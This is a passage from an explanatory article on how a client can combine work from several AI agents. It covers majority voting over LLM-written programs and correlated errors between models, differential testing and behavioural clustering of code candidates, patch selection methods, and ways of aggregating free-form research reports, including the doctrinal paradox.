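Voting removes nearly all of the worst program's other failures, because no other program makes them. It helps much less with the circle mistake, which 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) share. On the 419 inputs, a vote of three randomly chosen programs is wrong 31.3% of the time, and a vote of five 26.6% of the time. Adding voters lowers the error rate only because fewer than half of the programs share the mistake. A vote of all 48 would have made no errors, since no more than 18 programs failed on any input. If 30 of the 48 had computed the wrong circle, a vote of three would have failed on those inputs 69% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a single program.

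The worst program also had only a 12% chance of getting into the study, because it fails on about 1% of inputs and had to pass 200 random tests. A screen of 1,000 tests would almost certainly have rejected it. A program whose only fault is the circle mistake has a 92% chance of passing 200 tests. So, if the client has a reference to test against, a longer screen would remove most of the failures that voting removed in this experiment, but the shared mistake could easily pass both the screen and the vote.

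Voting still has some value for a client who can't tell good agents from bad ones, because it protects against an unlucky choice. The worst single program fails on thousands of inputs per million, while no group of three fails on more than 419. But the experiment covers a single specification, with one attempt per combination of model and language, so it doesn't show how often agents share a mistake as widespread as this one. The specification has also been public since the 1980s, and the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

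### More problems, with weaker models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages. They used three styles of prompt: a plain request, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. They left out problems that almost all or almost none of the models solved. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, much as a client would throw away obviously broken work.

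To measure whether two programs fail together, they compared the number of tests that both fail with the number expected by chance. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, chance gives an overlap of

E = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

The researchers then took the difference between the actual overlap and E, the overlap expected by chance, and divided it by the standard deviation. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average. The score is 3.0 if they fail the same three tests and about 1.6 if they share two. Programs that fail independently would average zero. Across all pairs, the average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The overlap was statistically significant for about two thirds of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

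Nogueira and colleagues report that voting raised reliability slightly, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have reached roughly 0.95, so it achieved only 44% of the possible gain. These reliability figures are puzzlingly high, because the study counts a program as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test, and only 68% of the programs left after screening did. Averaging by problem rather than by program may explain some of the gap. The 44% figure is probably a better guide than the reliability figures.

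Mixing models helped most. Groups of five programs achieved 24% of the possible gain when one model wrote them all and 44% when the groups mixed models. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompt styles raised it only from 42% to 44%, even though one style asked for originality. A client who sends one model three differently worded requests therefore shouldn't expect much extra protection. The study didn't test the stronger intervention of telling each agent which method to use, which Littlewood and Miller's argument supports.

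The choice of models also made a large difference. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five. Groups of five programs from two of the weaker models did worse than those programs did on average alone. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97.

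Programs that fail different tests may still have misunderstood the problem in the same way. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. One problem asked which values on a grid were connected, given their positions. The 34 programs they examined for it showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same flaw: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing only the failed tests would have made these programs look far more diverse than they were.

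The study has two limits as a guide to today's agents. Most of its models were small or already old when it appeared, and they wrote their programs from a prompt, whereas a coding agent can run and correct its program before handing it over. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so mixing better agents might help more. But contest problems have precise descriptions and one correct behaviour, while real tasks are usually vaguer, which gives agents more chances to make the same wrong guess.

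Almeida and colleagues report more encouraging results, but they count a pair of programs as failing only if both fail. They generated programs for three number problems with 14 models in four languages, and found that pairs could be more reliable than single programs, especially pairs from different sources. The size of the gain depended on the problem, the language and the settings used to generate the code. These results are an upper limit on the reliability a client could get from two programs, because there is no vote, and when the outputs differ the client still has to find out which is right.

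### When the wrong answers match

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can see whether two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer. These matching errors harm a vote the most.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Two wrong models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if wrong answers were random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

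Part of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even models with nothing in common might pick the same one. A vote fails whether the models share a mistake for this reason or because companies built them in similar ways.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with matching errors. On Helm, having the same developer added only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered much more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated rate of matching errors was about 74%, compared with 60% for an average pair from different companies. On the Hugging Face questions, shared origins mattered more. Having the same developer added about seven points and having the same base architecture about eight, while similar accuracy added five. On both leaderboards, the better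 models shared more of their wrong answers.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that stronger models' programs had less overlapping failures, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether programs fail the same tests more often than chance predicts, given how many tests each one fails. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether their answers matched. Strong models may fail together less often but still give the same wrong answer when they do. The tasks also differed, and neither study tested today's best models, so it is hard to know which pattern would hold for a client's own work.

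Models also made similar errors in a judgement task without fixed options. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies had an average correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because any quirk in the human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction. Still, the result suggests that a second model's opinion on a matter of judgement may add less than a client would hope.

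### A vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that lawyers had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote got about 48 questions wrong, and on 43 of those at least one model had chosen the right answer.

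When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one model missed may inflate this figure, since a lone wrong answer counts as full agreement. Comparing the vote's accuracy with that of independent voters gives clearer evidence. The 15 models were right 74.5% of the time on average, and the majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

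Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help and that clients should turn to better models or authoritative sources. Their comparison supports this for a client who already knows which model is best, since Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant. But the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by almost ten percentage points. Voting would have helped a client with no idea which vendor was best a good deal, though a client who could run a few hundred test questions first would have done better to choose a single model. Every vote also counted equally, even those from models that were right less than 60% of the time, so a panel of only the top four might have done better.

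The study also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups followed ability more than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that the strong models share mistakes, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on at least 80% of the questions. Measuring agreement only on the questions that both got wrong avoids this problem.

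### Does choosing different models help?

It is tempting to pick a panel of vendors that often disagree. Kim's tests of 30 models suggest that this mostly selects weak ones. For any two models, the average error rate breaks down as follows:

average error = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong

A pair can therefore disagree more either because it has fewer shared errors or because its members are less accurate, and in practice the second effect dominated. Among the groups of three, those that disagreed more gained less from voting, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between disagreement and the vote's advantage over the best member. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order of two lists.)

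Kim then compared groups while holding the accuracy of their best member and their average accuracy fixed. Most of the links between diversity and gain shrank, changed sign or depended on the statistical method. The exception was that groups in which pairs of members more often failed on the same question gained less from voting, with a correlation of −0.43. The correlation was negative in nearly every check, but it varied from −0.18 to −0.57 and was weakest on hard questions.

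Shared failures are more useful for explaining why votes fail than for predicting when they will succeed. Given one winning and one losing group that the analysis hadn't seen, a prediction based on shared failures would pick the winner about 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. Measuring shared failures also requires an answer key, and a client who has one can use it to find the best agent.

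Voting did help about one in ten of Kim's groups beat their best member. That count left out many of the harder questions. Scoring each group on the questions its own members had answered restored most of them and gave 8%, so the missing questions don't explain why wins were so rare. These wins were for individual groups within one benchmark, and the study offers no reliable way to pick such a group beforehand.

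### Why the errors coincide

When almost every model gets a question wrong, the question or its answer key may be at fault. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, then asked experts to review the 20 questions that the fewest models got right, mixed with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Without knowing which were which, the experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hardest 20 but only five of the easiest. They often blamed vague wording or more than one defensible answer.

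The Colombian law questions had similar faults. Several of the hardest asked about a particular resolution that the models weren't given, and one depended on a 2024 court ruling that probably came after their training. Voting can't supply a document that none of the agents has seen. One answer option also contradicted itself, reading "thirty percent (10%)".

Other errors coincide because the task is hard in a way that invites a particular shortcut, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty would predict. The circumcircle is easy to compute and usually gives the right result, so agents from different companies all used it, much as the students' programs had coincided in their geometric calculations. Shared training text, with the same textbook formulas and common solutions, is another plausible cause, but none of these studies separates its effect from that of the task's difficulty.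 Nogueira and colleagues argue that the errors did not come from models memorising the same contest solutions, because a memorised correct solution would not have failed.

Finally, two products may use the same model, or closely related ones. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Because they had an answer key and thousands of questions, they could see that votes from both models provided little more information than a vote from one.

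## How can code from several agents be compared without knowing the right answer?

The researchers who measured shared mistakes had a reference program or an answer key. A client that receives five programs has neither, but it can run them all on the same inputs and check where their outputs differ. Software engineers call this differential testing and have long used it on compilers and databases, where several products should do the same job. If two outputs differ, either at least one program is wrong or the task description allows both answers.

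Suppose a client asks five agents for a function that takes a year and returns the number of days in February. All five functions return 28 for 2023 and 29 for 2024, but for 1900, three return 29 and two return 28. The three check only whether the year is divisible by four, while the other two also apply the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A majority vote would therefore select a faulty function. But a client who sees that the functions disagree on 1900 can find the correct answer in a minute by checking a calendar for that year, without reading any code.

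### Why comparing the text fails

Source code is a poor basis for comparison, although comparing it would take less computation than running the programs. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, and a faulty program of several hundred lines may differ from a correct one by a single character, such as `<` in place of `<=`.

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) measured how badly textual agreement can perform as a way to select code. Ten open models from five families each produced ten candidates per problem. Each selection method kept ten of these 100 candidates, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed the tests. The consensus method kept the candidates whose text and structure most resembled all the others.

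On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the best single model fixed 112 of 525 bugs. In total, 205 bugs were fixed by at least one model, so perfect selection among the models' answers would have fixed 83% more than the best model. Consensus selection fixed only 25. Keeping each model's first candidate fixed 97, and a method that chose candidates as unlike one another as possible fixed 164. Consensus also did worse than the best model on the other two benchmarks, solving 69 problems against 122 on one and 103 against 155 on the other. Vallecillos-Ruiz et al. call this the "popularity trap", because the models often produced similar-looking wrong code and consensus selected it.

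The experiment may overstate the trap for a client, for two reasons. First, ten similar candidates amount to little more than one guess, so a diverse selection of ten is more likely to include a correct one, but this helps only a client whose tests are good enough to find it. Second, the models were weak. Even with ten tries, the best of them fixed only 21% of the Defects4J bugs, and when most candidates are wrong, the most popular one usually is too.

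### Running the candidates

The client first removes differences that don't matter. If two patches differ only in comments or spacing, it needs to run only one of them. It also has to clean up the outputs, or a stray space at the end of a line will make two correct programs look different. But removing too much hides real differences. If the client converts every output to text before comparing, a function that returns the number 28 matches one that returns the characters "28", even though the second would break any program that tries to add the result to a number.

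The client then needs inputs that reveal differences between the programs, and ordinary inputs often don't. The five February functions agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. Over the whole calendar they disagree on three years in every 400, so 100 randomly chosen years have only a 53% chance of including one of those years. The circle mistake that 18 coding agents' programs shared showed up on 419 of a million random inputs.

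Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for unusual inputs automatically. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, and a coverage-guided one also records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and alters them to make more. If a February function has a separate branch for century years, the fuzzer will keep an input that triggers it. But if the client fuzzes only one of the three faulty functions, 1900 follows the same path as 2024, so it adds no coverage and the fuzzer may discard it. Fuzzing every candidate and pooling the inputs avoids this problem.

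A model can also write the inputs. It may think of century years at once, because it draws on the description and on general knowledge rather than on the code. If the model also writes the expected output for each input, the client can reject candidates that fail these tests. However, the model's expected output may be wrong. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such tests are, using 619 software issues and 82,579 patches that official tests had marked as right or wrong. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 89% of the wrong patches on average, but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Those written by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% of the wrong patches and accepted 76% of the right ones. The benchmark leaves out the issues that were easiest to write tests for, so the models would probably do better on everyday work. Even so, a client with one right patch among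 three could easily throw it away by filtering with such tests. The client can avoid relying on the expected outputs by running the candidates on the inputs alone and comparing what they return.

Every candidate must run in the same environment, with the same library versions, files and data, and the client must restore that environment before each run. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from what an earlier program left behind. For each input, the client records the output, any error and the exit code, a number that shows whether the program finished normally. Before counting matching results, it should set aside programs that crash on ordinary inputs, because five programs that crash in the same way would otherwise count as a large group in agreement.

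Behavioural clustering then groups the candidates that gave the same outputs. The client can choose a program from one group, usually the largest, or report the inputs on which the groups' answers differ, with each group's answer. The report can be very short. For example, the years 1800, 1900 and 2100 all divide the February functions in the same way, so one of them is enough. In a product such as GitHub's Agent HQ, where people compare the patches themselves, this report would show them where to look.

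Running two programs can reveal a difference, but agreement on every input tried doesn't prove that they are equivalent. For small functions, a formal equivalence checker can sometimes prove equivalence for all possible inputs. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had models rewrite 30 functions from cryptography and multimedia libraries and obtained 234 versions that a checker proved equivalent to the originals. The tool discards any version that it can't prove equivalent within set time and memory limits, so the approach suits short functions much better than whole programs. It also starts from an original that the user trusts. A client without one could still check two vendors' functions against each other, but a proof would show only that they behave alike, and they might share a mistake.

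### From AlphaCode to DiffCodeGen

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, made behavioural clustering well known. It generated a very large number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement. A separate model then wrote new inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the surviving programs by their outputs. The inputs didn't need known answers, because they served only to separate the programs. AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to a limit of ten, so the largest group didn't have to be right. A client who needs one program doesn't have those extra attempts.

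CodeT, which researchers at Microsoft published soon afterwards, let tests vote alongside programs. A model writes many programs and also many tests with expected outputs. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests in one group, and gives the group a score:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

Suppose the model writes ten correct tests for ordinary years and one for 1900. The three faulty February functions pass ten tests and score 3 × 10 = 30, while the two correct ones pass eleven and score 2 × 11 = 22, so the faulty group still wins. If the model writes six correct tests for years like 1900 instead of one, the correct pair scores 2 × 16 = 32 and wins. Correct tests can therefore overturn a wrong majority if enough of them cover the disputed case. But when the same model writes the programs and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, and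 tests that expect 29 for 1900 would raise the faulty group's score.

DiffCodeGen, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, returns to grouping by outputs alone and replaces the model-written inputs with fuzzing. It obtains 18 candidates from one model, for example by sampling the model 18 times or by rewording the request in 18 ways. It picks one candidate as the reference, fuzzes it for a minute, and runs all 18 on the inputs that the fuzzer kept. The distance between programs i and j is then

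d(i, j) = inputs on which their results differ / inputs that both programs ran

Two results match if they have the same exit code and the same cleaned-up output. Two programs with no inputs in common get the maximum distance of 1.

DiffCodeGen starts with each program in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, until two are left. It then returns the medoid of the larger cluster, which is the program with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. If the fuzzer kept eight years and one of them was 1900, the faulty February functions would be at distance 0 from one another and 1/8 from the correct ones. The three faulty functions would form one cluster and the two correct ones the other, so DiffCodeGen would return a faulty function without warning. The method can confidently choose a wrong program when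 most candidates share a misconception, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

DiffCodeGen was tested on two sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. With repeated sampling, every model solved a larger share of the problems, with gains of 1.5 to 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini improved from 40.9% to 54.4%, while GPT-5 nano, which already solved 88.5% of the same set, reached 91.2%. The table compares DiffCodeGen with two methods that need the model to write inputs or tests: a majority vote on generated tests, and SkyCoder, which scores candidates by how often their outputs match on model-written inputs.

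| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen came first for three of these four models and ran much faster than its rivals. With GPT-4o mini, it finished the whole benchmark in 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder, because it chose between the candidates without calling the model again.

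The clustering itself contributed little. When He and colleagues skipped it for GPT-4.1 nano and returned the medoid of all 18 candidates, the model solved 53.4% of problems, compared with 54.4% with two clusters. The difference is about five problems in 511, which may be due to chance. Clustering probably made little difference because, in 293 of the 511 problems, the larger cluster held at least 17 of the 18 programs, so the method discarded at most one. Most of the benefit seems to come from running the programs and choosing a typical one.

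Using a model to choose sometimes worked better than clustering. When GPT-4.1 mini was given the recorded inputs and outputs and scored each candidate from 1 to 10, GPT-4.1 nano's result on the other LiveCodeBench set rose from 46.4% to 50.9%. For programs written by the two stronger models, the judge did no better than clustering.

A client of several vendors will usually have far fewer than 18 candidates. With four candidates from GPT-4.1 nano, DiffCodeGen solved 51.9% of problems, compared with 47.4% for a single candidate. That is almost two thirds of the gain from 18. But those candidates all came from one model, and nobody has shown how DiffCodeGen performs on a handful of programs from rival vendors. Different models share fewer errors, which should help, though a weak vendor's program makes up a larger share of a small pool.

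### Voting on patches to an existing codebase

A bug fix in a large codebase is harder to run in isolation than a contest program, so repair systems often vote on the text of the patch. Google's internal repair agent, Passerine, makes several attempts at each bug and discards patches that fail the existing tests or other checks. In the remaining patches, it replaces the names of variables and functions with numbers and standardises the spacing, so that patches that differ only in naming or spacing become identical. It chooses a patch from the largest group of identical ones and breaks ties in favour of the shorter patch.

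Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, found that voting by grouping matching patches works against patches that include a test. Google's developers wanted a test with each fix, since a test that fails before the fix and passes after it makes the patch easier to trust. But agents that write the same fix tend to write different tests for it. If six attempts contain the same right fix with six different tests, and four contain the same wrong fix with no test, each of the six gets one vote and the wrong fix wins with four. Breaking ties in favour of the shorter patch also works against patches with a test.

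Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to group the patches by the fix alone, then prefer a patch with a test from the largest group. On 120 bugs with 20 attempts at each, 16% of the patches chosen this way had both a working fix and a working test, compared with 8% under the old rule. The new rule was slightly worse at finding working fixes, choosing one for 76% of the bugs that at least one attempt had fixed, compared with 81% before. The same principle applies to anything else that agents can vary without changing the fix, such as comments or documentation.

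The vote was much better at choosing between right and wrong patches than at recognising that every patch was wrong. The old rule found a working fix for 81% of the bugs where at least one attempt had succeeded, but only 30% of the patches it chose worked. These figures imply that all 20 attempts had failed for more than 60% of the bugs for which it chose a patch. Running code helped to separate working patches from wrong ones. Across all attempts, 18% of patches worked, compared with 44% of those whose own test failed on the buggy code and passed on the patched code.

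Some systems combine these steps. *InfCode-C++* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, merges equivalent patches, discards those that fail a test reproducing the bug or further generated tests, and then has a model vote on the rest.

PatchFusion, presented in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares small edits instead of whole patches. It first groups patches that change the same files and use similar names, and picks a representative from the strongest group. It then splits every patch into edits, each of which replaces one stretch of code with another, and rebuilds the representative using only edits that at least two patches share. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested it on patches that different repair systems had already submitted to public leaderboards, which is close to what a client of several vendors would have.

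In one case, the Python web framework Django launched a database shell without passing on the user's environment settings. The fix needed changes in two places. Each change appeared in three of the six submitted patches, but none of the six fixed the bug. PatchFusion combined the two changes into a patch that passed the official tests.

The table compares PatchFusion with other ways of choosing from the same patches, which came from six systems for the first benchmark and seven for the second.

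| Method | SWE-bench Verified (500 bugs) | SWE-bench Multilingual (300 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on identical patches | 384 | 217 |
| Random choice (expected) | 388 | 212 |
| Best single system | 396 | 218 |
| Most typical patch by wording | 403 | 219 |
| PatchFusion | 426 | 236 |
| Any-correct ceiling | 443 | 263 |

On the first benchmark, a vote on identical patches did worse than choosing at random, probably because patches from different systems rarely match exactly. Discarding patches that failed the existing tests before the vote raised the total to 392 bugs fixed, still fewer than the best single system. PatchFusion closed about two thirds of the gap between the best system and the ceiling. Most of that gain came from choosing better patches, since it fixed 421 bugs before the step that rebuilds the patch and 426 after. Yang and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,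 write a merged patch from the same candidates. It fixed only 317 bugs, partly because 96 of its patches were malformed and couldn't be applied.

PatchFusion shows that comparing the text of patches can help identify correct ones when the comparison is fine enough. It doesn't show that comparing text works better than comparing behaviour, because none of the rival methods ran the patches on new inputs. Its lead may also depend on a strong pool of candidate patches. On the first benchmark, a randomly chosen patch already fixed 78% of the bugs, so edits that appeared in several patches were usually right. On Defects4J, where the candidates were ten samples from one model and most were wrong, PatchFusion fixed 87 of 371 bugs, more than any other selector but well below what a perfect selector would have fixed.

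### What gets in the way in real repositories

Contest problems suit behavioural clustering because each program reads text and prints an answer. Code in a working system often reads and changes stored data. For example, a function that cancels an order needs a database with an order in it, and a fuzzer that generates random text will almost never build a valid one. If DiffCodeGen can't generate useful inputs for such a function, it returns the reference program without comparing anything. The client can supply realistic records instead, but it must then compare what each program changed in the database as well as what it returned, because two versions may both report success when only one issued the refund.

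Programs that depend on chance or timing cause false alarms. If two identical functions add a timestamp to their output and run a second apart, DiffCodeGen would count their outputs as different. The client can fix the clock and the source of random numbers, and run each program several times on the same input. If a program's output varies between runs, the client should ignore that output or compare only the parts that stay the same.

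Sometimes it isn't obvious what to run. To fuzz a single function, the client needs a driver, a short program that turns the fuzzer's random data into valid arguments and calls the function with them. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nano wrote the drivers and 92% to 97% of them worked, but the functions came from contest problems and took simple arguments. A patch to a large codebase may change ten files without providing a single function to call, and three vendors may give the same new function three different names. A client who plans to compare results can prevent mismatched names by specifying the function's name, arguments and return value in the task description.

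The hardest obstacle is behaviour that the task description leaves open, because programs can then differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a function that returns the number of days in February gives 28 for the year 1500 if it applies today's rules to every date, but 29 if it follows the calendar in use at the time. Fuzzers produce many inputs like this, along with negative years and years written as words. If the client counts every difference equally, inputs that nobody will ever send may decide which group of matching programs is largest.

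Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in a real project, the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tests that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix, as they should. But the tests also required an error when the setting was empty, which the issue never mentioned, so they rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. They didn't check the order of the addresses, which the issue also left out but the official tests check, so they accepted a patch that the official tests rejected. Overall, they accepted only 49% of the correct patches for this issue. Running the rival patches with an empty setting would have exposed the question of whether it should cause an error, and the maintainers could have answered it before anyone chose a patch.

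## How can reports be combined when no two say the same thing?

A client can compare programs by running them on the same inputs, but can't do this with reports. Three agents that research the same question will choose different headings, cover different points and describe the same fact in different words. The client can make the reports comparable by imposing a common structure, but most ways of doing so discard some of what the agents found.

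Suppose a company is thinking of buying a smaller firm and asks three vendors to research it.

### Forms and medians

The most structured method is to give every agent the same form, with fields for the firm's annual revenue, the number of employees, whether it is solvent and whether its main patent is valid. The client can then compare the answers field by field and count the agents' votes on each yes-or-no question. The form must define each field, because one agent may take "revenue" to mean the last calendar year and another the last financial year. Each field also needs a "could not establish" option, since an agent that found nothing would otherwise have to guess, and its guess would count as a vote.

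A form leaves out whatever the client didn't think to ask about. If one agent discovers that the firm's chief engineer is about to leave, the form may have no field for it. An extra field for other findings would keep the discovery, but the client would then have to compare free text again.

Numerical estimates rarely match exactly, so the client can take the median, which is the middle value. If the agents estimate the revenue at 4.0, 4.4 and 41 million euros, the last figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The mean is 16.5 million, which is close to none of the estimates, but the median is 4.4 million. As long as most of the agents are roughly right, the median stays within the range of those agents' estimates, however far off the others are.

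But the median doesn't account for what each number measures. If three agents estimate the European market, the world market and the market for one product, the median is just the estimate for the middle-sized market. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. Three models were asked about New Zealand's structural-steel market and gave incompatible quantities for building projects. Another model compared the answers, and its notes included a warning against combining them "into a false average without stating methods".

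Medians of related numbers can also contradict one another. Here are three agents' figures for the firm, in millions of euros.

| | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Report B | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Report C | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Median | 110 | 90 | 10 |

Profit equals revenue minus costs in each report, but not when the client takes the median of each figure separately. Median revenue of 110 and median costs of 90 leave a profit of 20, which differs from the median profit. The client can avoid this by taking medians only for revenue and costs, then calculating profit from them.

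### Splitting reports into claims

If the agents write freely, the client can use a model to structure their reports afterwards. The model splits each report into claims, which are short statements that make sense on their own, such as "the firm's main patent expires in 2031". It then works out which claims from different reports mean the same thing and counts the reports that support each one.

One test for sameness comes from research on single models. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. They sampled several answers and put two in the same cluster if each implied the other. In its simplest form, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in cluster i, the semantic entropy is

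−Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. A low value is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, since the model may be repeating a learned mistake.

Grouping claims only when each implies the other can undercount support. Suppose report A says that the firm lost a patent case in Germany, and report B says only that it lost a patent case. A's claim implies B's, but B's doesn't imply A's, so the claims fall into separate clusters with one supporter each, even though both reports support the weaker claim. It is better to count a report as supporting every claim it implies, which gives the weaker claim two supporters and the stronger claim one.

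The matching model also makes mistakes. It may treat "about 10 million" as equivalent to both 9.6 million and 10.4 million but not treat those two as equivalent to each other, so the clusters can depend on the order in which it compares them. Splitting a report can separate a claim from its conditions, so "the patent is valid if the appeal fails" may end up on the list as "the patent is valid".

Counting becomes misleading when a report doesn't mention a claim. On a form, every agent answers every question, but an agent that leaves a claim out of a free-form report hasn't rejected it. If one agent learns that the firm's biggest customer plans to leave and the others never looked into customers, a majority vote drops the finding, although nobody disputed it. The client should therefore count contradictions separately from omissions. It can also turn an important lone claim into a question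 and put it to the other agents. Farquhar and others did something similar in 2024 when they extended semantic entropy to longer texts. They had a model write questions about each claim and then sampled fresh answers.

Counting reports also overstates the evidence when several of them rely on one source. If the firm's press release claims 300 customers and ten news sites reprint it, three agents can cite three different sites for the same unverified number. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens within single answers by auditing 256 from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had already passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited for the main claim didn't come from at least two independent origins. Another 27 answers had already failed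 the audit because they lacked a valid citation or relied on one source, so the share among answers that cited several sources was 37%.

Those figures describe one assistant, and reports from rival vendors could overlap more or less. But agents that search the same web will often find the same pages, so the client should trace citations to their origin and count reports that rely on the same origin as one. A model can help with this, though the choice of model matters. On test cases that Zhao and colleagues constructed, open models without special training correctly graded how an answer used its sources between 22% and 87% of the time.

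### When a vote on claims contradicts itself

Voting on claims one at a time can produce a report that makes no sense, even if every claim matches perfectly and rests on its own evidence. Suppose three agents agree that the company should buy the firm if and only if the firm is solvent and its patent is valid.

| | Solvent? | Patent valid? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | yes | yes | yes |
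| Report B | yes | no | no |
| Report C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each report is consistent, but the majority view is not, because it is that both conditions for buying the firm are met and that the firm should not be bought. Legal scholars first discussed this problem for courts in which several judges vote on a case, and called it the doctrinal paradox.

List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) proved that majority voting isn't the only procedure at fault. The theorem applies when two or more voters judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that joint claim. List and Pettit ask for a procedure that turns the voters' judgements into a collective set that is complete (it accepts either each claim or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both), and deductively closed (it includes every listed claim that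 follows from the ones it accepts).

List and Pettit then add three conditions. The procedure has to handle any combination of judgements that individually rational voters might make (universal domain), treat all voters alike (anonymity), and decide every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim (systematicity). They prove that no procedure can meet all the conditions, so a client has to drop at least one.

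The simplest choice is to give up systematicity. The client can put only the conditions to a vote and derive the recommendation from the results, which here leads to buying the firm, or put only the recommendation to a vote, which here leads to not buying it. The two procedures lead to different kinds of mistakes. The table shows how often each gives the right decision if each of the three agents judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors.

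| What is actually true | Vote on the two conditions | Vote on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one holds | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither holds | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the conditions approves more good purchases than voting on the recommendation, but also more bad ones. An agent recommends a purchase only if it accepts both conditions, so a mistake about either one will usually make it reject a good purchase. A client that would lose far more from a bad purchase than from a missed one should probably have the agents vote on the recommendation. But the client would then have no agreed reasons for its decision, and in the example the majority's findings on the conditions would contradict that decision.

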